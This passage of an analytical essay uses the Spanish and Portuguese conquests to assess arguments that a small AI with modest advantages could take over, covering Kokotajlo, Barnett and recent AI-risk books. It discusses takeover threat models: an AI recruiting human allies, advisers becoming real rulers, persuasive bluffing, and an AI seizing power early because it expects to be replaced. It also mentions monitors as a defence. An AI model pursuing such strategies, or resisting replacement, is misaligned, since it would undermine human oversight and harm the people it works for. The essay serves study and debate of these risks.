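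His next premise is that the conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources and completed their conquests largely without support from home. The Spanish Crown did not send Cortés an army, but the premise is misleading about the Spanish Caribbean, whose ships kept bringing him men, horses and powder, including some that Narváez and Garay had meant to use themselves.

Kokotajlo also thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their enemies', but not hugely better. To argue that it was not enough by itself, he imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it expertly, and leaving. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did.

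He is probably right, and he concludes that the missing factor was "strategic and diplomatic cunning", which the Spaniards owed to experience. But 500 Tlaxcalans with swords and horses would also have lacked ships to bring them more horses, and Chalco and Texcoco had never united behind Tlaxcala. Cortés could make separate agreements with all of them partly because he was an outsider, an advantage that a less cunning captain would also have had.

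The Spaniards' long practice of seizing rulers in the Caribbean is better evidence that experience matters. Kokotajlo later suggested Japan as a contrasting case. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government, and the man in charge stayed away from the Americans. Japan kept its independence despite a large gap in technology. Kokotajlo doubted that good information was the main reason, and Perry was seeking a treaty, not trying to conquer Japan.

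The last two premises are that the conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and that they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army in the middle of his campaign, and Pizarro later fought a civil war against other conquistadors. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might not need to know much about the world at the start, and that several AIs might succeed even while competing.

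He then argues that better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, military intelligence and propaganda might be enough for an AI takeover, without swarms of microscopic robots, if the AI also had about the same advantage in cunning over its enemies as the conquistadors had over theirs. He concludes that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think, though the historical cases are only suggestive and prove nothing about AI.

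The conquests are strong evidence against the claim that a conqueror must begin with more power than everyone else combined, because a single counterexample is enough to refute it. They are much weaker evidence about how likely an AI takeover is. Estimating that requires knowing how often small forces with modest advantages fail, and how closely an AI's position would resemble theirs.

### Barnett's objection and the tenfold calculation

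Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, objected that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. He cited Crosby and Diamond, and quoted an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. He argued that if most of a country dies and the survivors fight a civil war, an outsider's victory is poor evidence of what a slight military advantage can do. He thought people worried about AI should draw a lesson about engineered pandemics instead. He also thought Albuquerque's conquests did not belong in the argument, because they were mostly of trading ports.

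Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won without help from disease. He also argued that the Spanish victories would be almost as surprising even if disease had first removed 90 per cent of the empires' strength. If 500 men conquered an empire of five million people, they overthrew one 10,000 times their size, and disease on that scale would have reduced the odds against them to 1,000 to 1. He added that they would also have needed a time of disorder, but that wars and rebellions are common. He qualified his conclusion with the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew them after reading more history.

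The calculation assumes that a state which loses 90 per cent of its people loses 90 per cent of its power. Barnett thought that after so many deaths "you don't actually have a civilization", because the chain of command would have collapsed. One reader suggested that Barnett had in mind a loss of at least 99.9 per cent of the state's power, and both men accepted this account of their disagreement. A loss of 99.9 per cent would reduce the odds to 10 to 1. At Cuzco, fewer than 200 Spaniards and some 500 allies held out against probably worse odds.

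A simple formula shows how much depends on this assumption. Let *s* be the share of people who survive, and suppose that the state's power falls to *s* raised to some power *k*. If *k* is 1, power falls in step with population, as in Kokotajlo's calculation. A higher *k* means that deaths also damage the state's ability to organise the survivors. Starting from 10,000 to 1, the odds become:

| How power falls | 30% die | 90% die |
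|---|---|---|
| In step with population (*k* = 1) | 7,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| With its square (*k* = 2) | 4,900 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| With its cube (*k* = 3) | 3,430 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Barnett is right that the reply fails if *k* is large and 90 per cent of people die. But losses of that size took about a century. McCaa's best guess for Mexico in 1520 is about 30 per cent, and at that level the odds are still more than 3,000 to 1 even with the cube. Kokotajlo's calculation was too simple, but he conceded far more deaths than he needed to. For Peru, nobody knows how many people had died before Pizarro arrived.

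The Aztec empire lost power mainly when its towns changed sides, which the formula leaves out. By Navarrete's estimates, some 900 Spaniards faced about 40,000 defenders at Tenochtitlan, or 44 defenders for each Spaniard. Without a 30 per cent loss to smallpox, there would have been about 63. But the Spaniards also had nearly 100,000 allies, who shifted the odds more than a hundredfold, to 2.5 to 1 in the attackers' favour.

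Barnett could reply that the epidemic helped produce those allies. This may be true of some subject towns, since smallpox killed Cuitlahuac before he could assert his authority over them, but Tlaxcala had joined Cortés a year before the disease arrived there. Kokotajlo identified the crux as whether the two conquerors would have found people to ally with them and obey them if there had been no disease.

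Another reader questioned measuring an advantage by the odds it can overcome, arguing that if each conquest helps with the next, conquest spreads like a gene or an infection. Once the advantage passes some threshold, the size of the final conquest depends mostly on how much there is to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed and gave up looking for a fixed multiplier. On this view, the important question is whether Cortés had enough of an advantage to win his first allies, and the difference between odds of 10,000 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 hardly matters.

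### Kokotajlo's predictions and results

Kokotajlo based his essay on Wikipedia articles. When it attracted attention, he decided to read Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, about 1,400 pages. Before starting, he published predictions of what he would conclude, most with a confidence level, and he later reported the results.

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict after reading |
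|---|---|---|
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | True |
| Deaths from disease among his allies and his enemies were within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | True |
| The history would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Cortés knew much more than the Mexica about earlier Spanish encounters with Americans | 90% | Probably true, but less so than expected |
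| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | True |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro learned his strategy from Cortés's experience | 90% | True |
| The Incas knew at most vaguely what had happened to the Aztecs | 90% | True; they knew nothing |

He wrote that Cortés's chances without disease were definitely above 10 per cent and possibly above 50. He had expected steel armour to be the most important technology, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gave this exact order only a 20 per cent chance of being right. After reading Prescott, he moved horses ahead of armour and added ships in fifth place, though he wondered whether ships should be higher because the brigantines might have been necessary to the victory. He again thought horses mattered most in Peru.

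Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing down in advance what would count against his argument, which few people who argue from history do. But he judged the results himself, and a reader pointed out that many of the predictions were too vague to score.

Another reader objected to the use of Prescott's book because he wrote it in the first half of the nineteenth century, when many of the documents historians now use were not available. The reader recommended starting with Restall's *Seven Myths* instead. Kokotajlo replied that the modern books looked more tendentious, since they argued for a thesis while Prescott mainly recounted events. The reader answered that recounting events also means choosing which ones to include.

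The choice of book affected the results. Kokotajlo's estimate of Cortés's chances rested partly on his belief that Cortés ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox came. Brooks and Townsend have given good reasons to doubt this traditional story. Kokotajlo also concluded that the Mexica should have stopped trying to capture victims for sacrifice and concentrated on killing Spaniards, although the Mexica killed hundreds of Spaniards in a single night. Prescott's account is more reliable on the pikes, ships and cavalry.

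Kokotajlo later read Charles Mann's *1493* and thought it exaggerated the effect of smallpox by treating the retreat of June 1520 as a failed first assault on Tenochtitlan and the siege as a successful second one. He objected that a few hundred men escaping from a city and a huge allied army besieging it are not two attempts at the same thing. His criticism is fair, and it is a reason to be careful when comparing Cortés's strength before and after the epidemic.

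### Recent uses of the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". The comparison gives a false picture of the war. By Hassig's estimate, the Mexica killed about two thirds of Cortés's men during the Noche Triste, and Cortés came back with about a hundred allies for every Spaniard.

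The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking made a similar comparison but overstated it, saying that a group with swords will always lose to a group with guns. Ndongo and its allies badly defeated the Portuguese in 1589, and Quizo's men destroyed whole columns of Spanish horsemen, mainly with boulders.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would easily defeat humanity. They compare the fight to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). They imagine a gap so wide that allies and tactics hardly matter, whereas Kokotajlo uses the conquests to argue that a much narrower gap might be enough. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be that far ahead could still accept Kokotajlo's argument.

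Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a superintelligence might struggle against billions of people and other AI systems trying to stop it. He also finds the book's fictional takeover implausible, because the AI's makers build a system that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but do no real safety testing. Kraus was right that developers would not simply ignore the dangers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at hacking.

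Barnett has also replied to the book. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that it relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence. They expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. They compare AI systems at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which could not conquer anyone. During this stage, people could notice and correct problems.

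Cortés also passed through such a middle stage. For months he lived in Tenochtitlan and depended on the Mexica for food, and they did not remove him while they could. The Mapuche, who had longer to learn, made much better use of their time. A gradual rise gives defenders a chance to respond, but they have to recognise the danger and agree on what to do about it.

### What each explanation of the conquests would imply

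Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that even slightly different stories of AI takeover suggest different research and policies. The same is true of different explanations of the conquests.

If one decisive domain was enough for the Spaniards, the most important task is to identify and guard the domain that could be decisive for AI. Barnett considered disease the obvious candidate. He suggested that even a technologically primitive tribe could take over the world if it were immune to an illness that was killing everyone else, since it could wait and then settle the empty land. Kokotajlo found this very implausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other candidates, including "super-persuasion" and the ability to destroy rivals' nuclear weapons and AI systems, but leaves open what capability a decisive strategic advantage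 would require.

If the Spaniards won through many modest leads, people looking for one alarming AI capability could miss the danger. Kokotajlo gives the example of a camera-equipped rifle that fires only when the bullet will hit, which would let a soldier shoot around a corner without leaving cover. Elsewhere he imagines AI designing better drones and rockets for North Korea. Its army might then fight far better than anyone expected without looking fundamentally different from other armies, just as Spanish and Aztec armies both consisted mainly of men on foot with shields.

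If an attacker needs all of its compounding advantages to win, defenders may be able to stop it by taking away just one. The Mexica had this idea when they tried to burn the Spanish brigantines before the siege. Kraus suggests ordinary precautions that could take away one of an AI's advantages, such as tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and simpler AI systems that watch more capable ones for signs of malice. But if the attacker has much more power than it needs, blocking one advantage will achieve little.

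If allies were the most important cause, an AI's own resources would be a poor guide to its power, just as the number of Spaniards is a poor guide to the strength of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down the rest. Most of the people helping such an AI would probably believe, as the Tlaxcalans did, that they were pursuing their own interests. It would then matter a great deal whether governments and factions could trust each other enough to refuse its help.

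Kokotajlo also noticed how much the conquerors gained by claiming to represent a distant power that would soon send more men. Cortés did this while rebelling against the governor of Cuba. An AI might similarly tell people that every later AI would give them the same advice, so they might as well deal with this one.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a domestic precedent, the coup of 11 September 1973 in which the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. The paper suggests that an AI might one day organise something similar through remote coordination. In one respect a coup is a closer comparison than a conquest, because an AI would probably begin inside the institutions it took over. But the Chilean officers already commanded an army, and an AI would have to acquire an army or persuade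 the commanders of an existing one.

### Rival conquerors and premature attempts

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, by the economist James Miller, is about how rivals affect the timing of a takeover. A conqueror who expects a rival to strike first may attack before he is ready. Cortés had reason to hurry, since Velázquez could have replaced him or sent another captain. An AI that expected its makers to replace it, or a stronger AI to overtake it, might try to seize power while its chances of success were still poor.

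A premature attempt by an AI to take control is more likely to fail, and a failure might alert people to the danger. The Mexica had such a warning in 1517, when Hernández de Córdoba's expedition failed, but Moctezuma still had to decide what to do when the next ships came. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an essay partly about AI, stresses how hard his problem was when strangers with unknown animals and technology entered his lands.

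Rivalry among the Spaniards did not save the Mexica either, since most of Narváez's men ended up in Cortés's army. In Peru, the conquistadors kept control even though they soon went to war with each other. Competing AI systems may hold one another back, as Kraus hopes, but one may also absorb another's resources.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Spain could send more men to America, but the Mexica could not reach Spain, so the Spaniards could lose an expedition without risking their own country. An AI would run, at least at first, on computers in buildings that people own, guard and supply with power, and it would have no homeland across an ocean. But an AI can copy itself in minutes if it has the computers, much faster than Cortés could get reinforcements from Hispaniola.

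The Mexica and Incas also faced weapons and animals that they had never seen and could not produce. People today build AI systems, test them and use them for their own defence. This large difference makes our position more like that of the Asian states that copied Portuguese guns. The difference would matter less if an AI invented things that nobody else understood, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

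The Spaniards wanted labour and tribute, so they had reason to keep their subjects alive. An AI that could run factories and power stations without people would not have that reason. Until an AI could do this, it would depend on human workers even more than Cortés depended on porters.

Taking over the world is also harder than taking over a region. One reader of the talk estimated that premodern empires seldom grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Kokotajlo answered that distance and language make large empires harder to run. These problems might limit an AI less, since it can communicate instantly and in any language.

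Another reader asked Kokotajlo why small groups do not take over countries more often today if modest advantages are enough. The reader suggested that leading nations might punish the attempt, or that it would make too little money. Atahualpa had no powerful allies abroad who might have punished Pizarro.

The conquests were also slower than Kokotajlo's summary suggests. The reader who criticised his use of Prescott argued that the Spaniards had not really conquered the Americas at this time, because they ruled most people through existing local powers. Kokotajlo replied that what matters is how long the defenders still have a realistic chance to drive the invaders out. This is a useful criterion, although historians can only guess when that chance disappeared. In Peru it still existed in 1536, nearly four years after Cajamarca. In Mexico it may have disappeared as soon as Tenochtitlan fell,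 because Cortés's allies had no common organisation except the one he led.

### How large AI leads are now

The Mexica were at a disadvantage against Spanish metal weapons and horses because they could not catch up within the two years of the war. It made no difference that Eurasians had used both for thousands of years. The best open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading closed ones, and even a lead that short could matter in a conflict that ended before the open models caught up.

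The value of an AI lead likewise depends on how much the leader can do before its rivals have the same abilities. If progress became ten times faster, as in the situation Aschenbrenner has in mind, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. If progress stays steady, a rival with a slightly older model will be able to counter most of what the leader does, as the sultan of Gujarat could counter the Portuguese with his own field guns.
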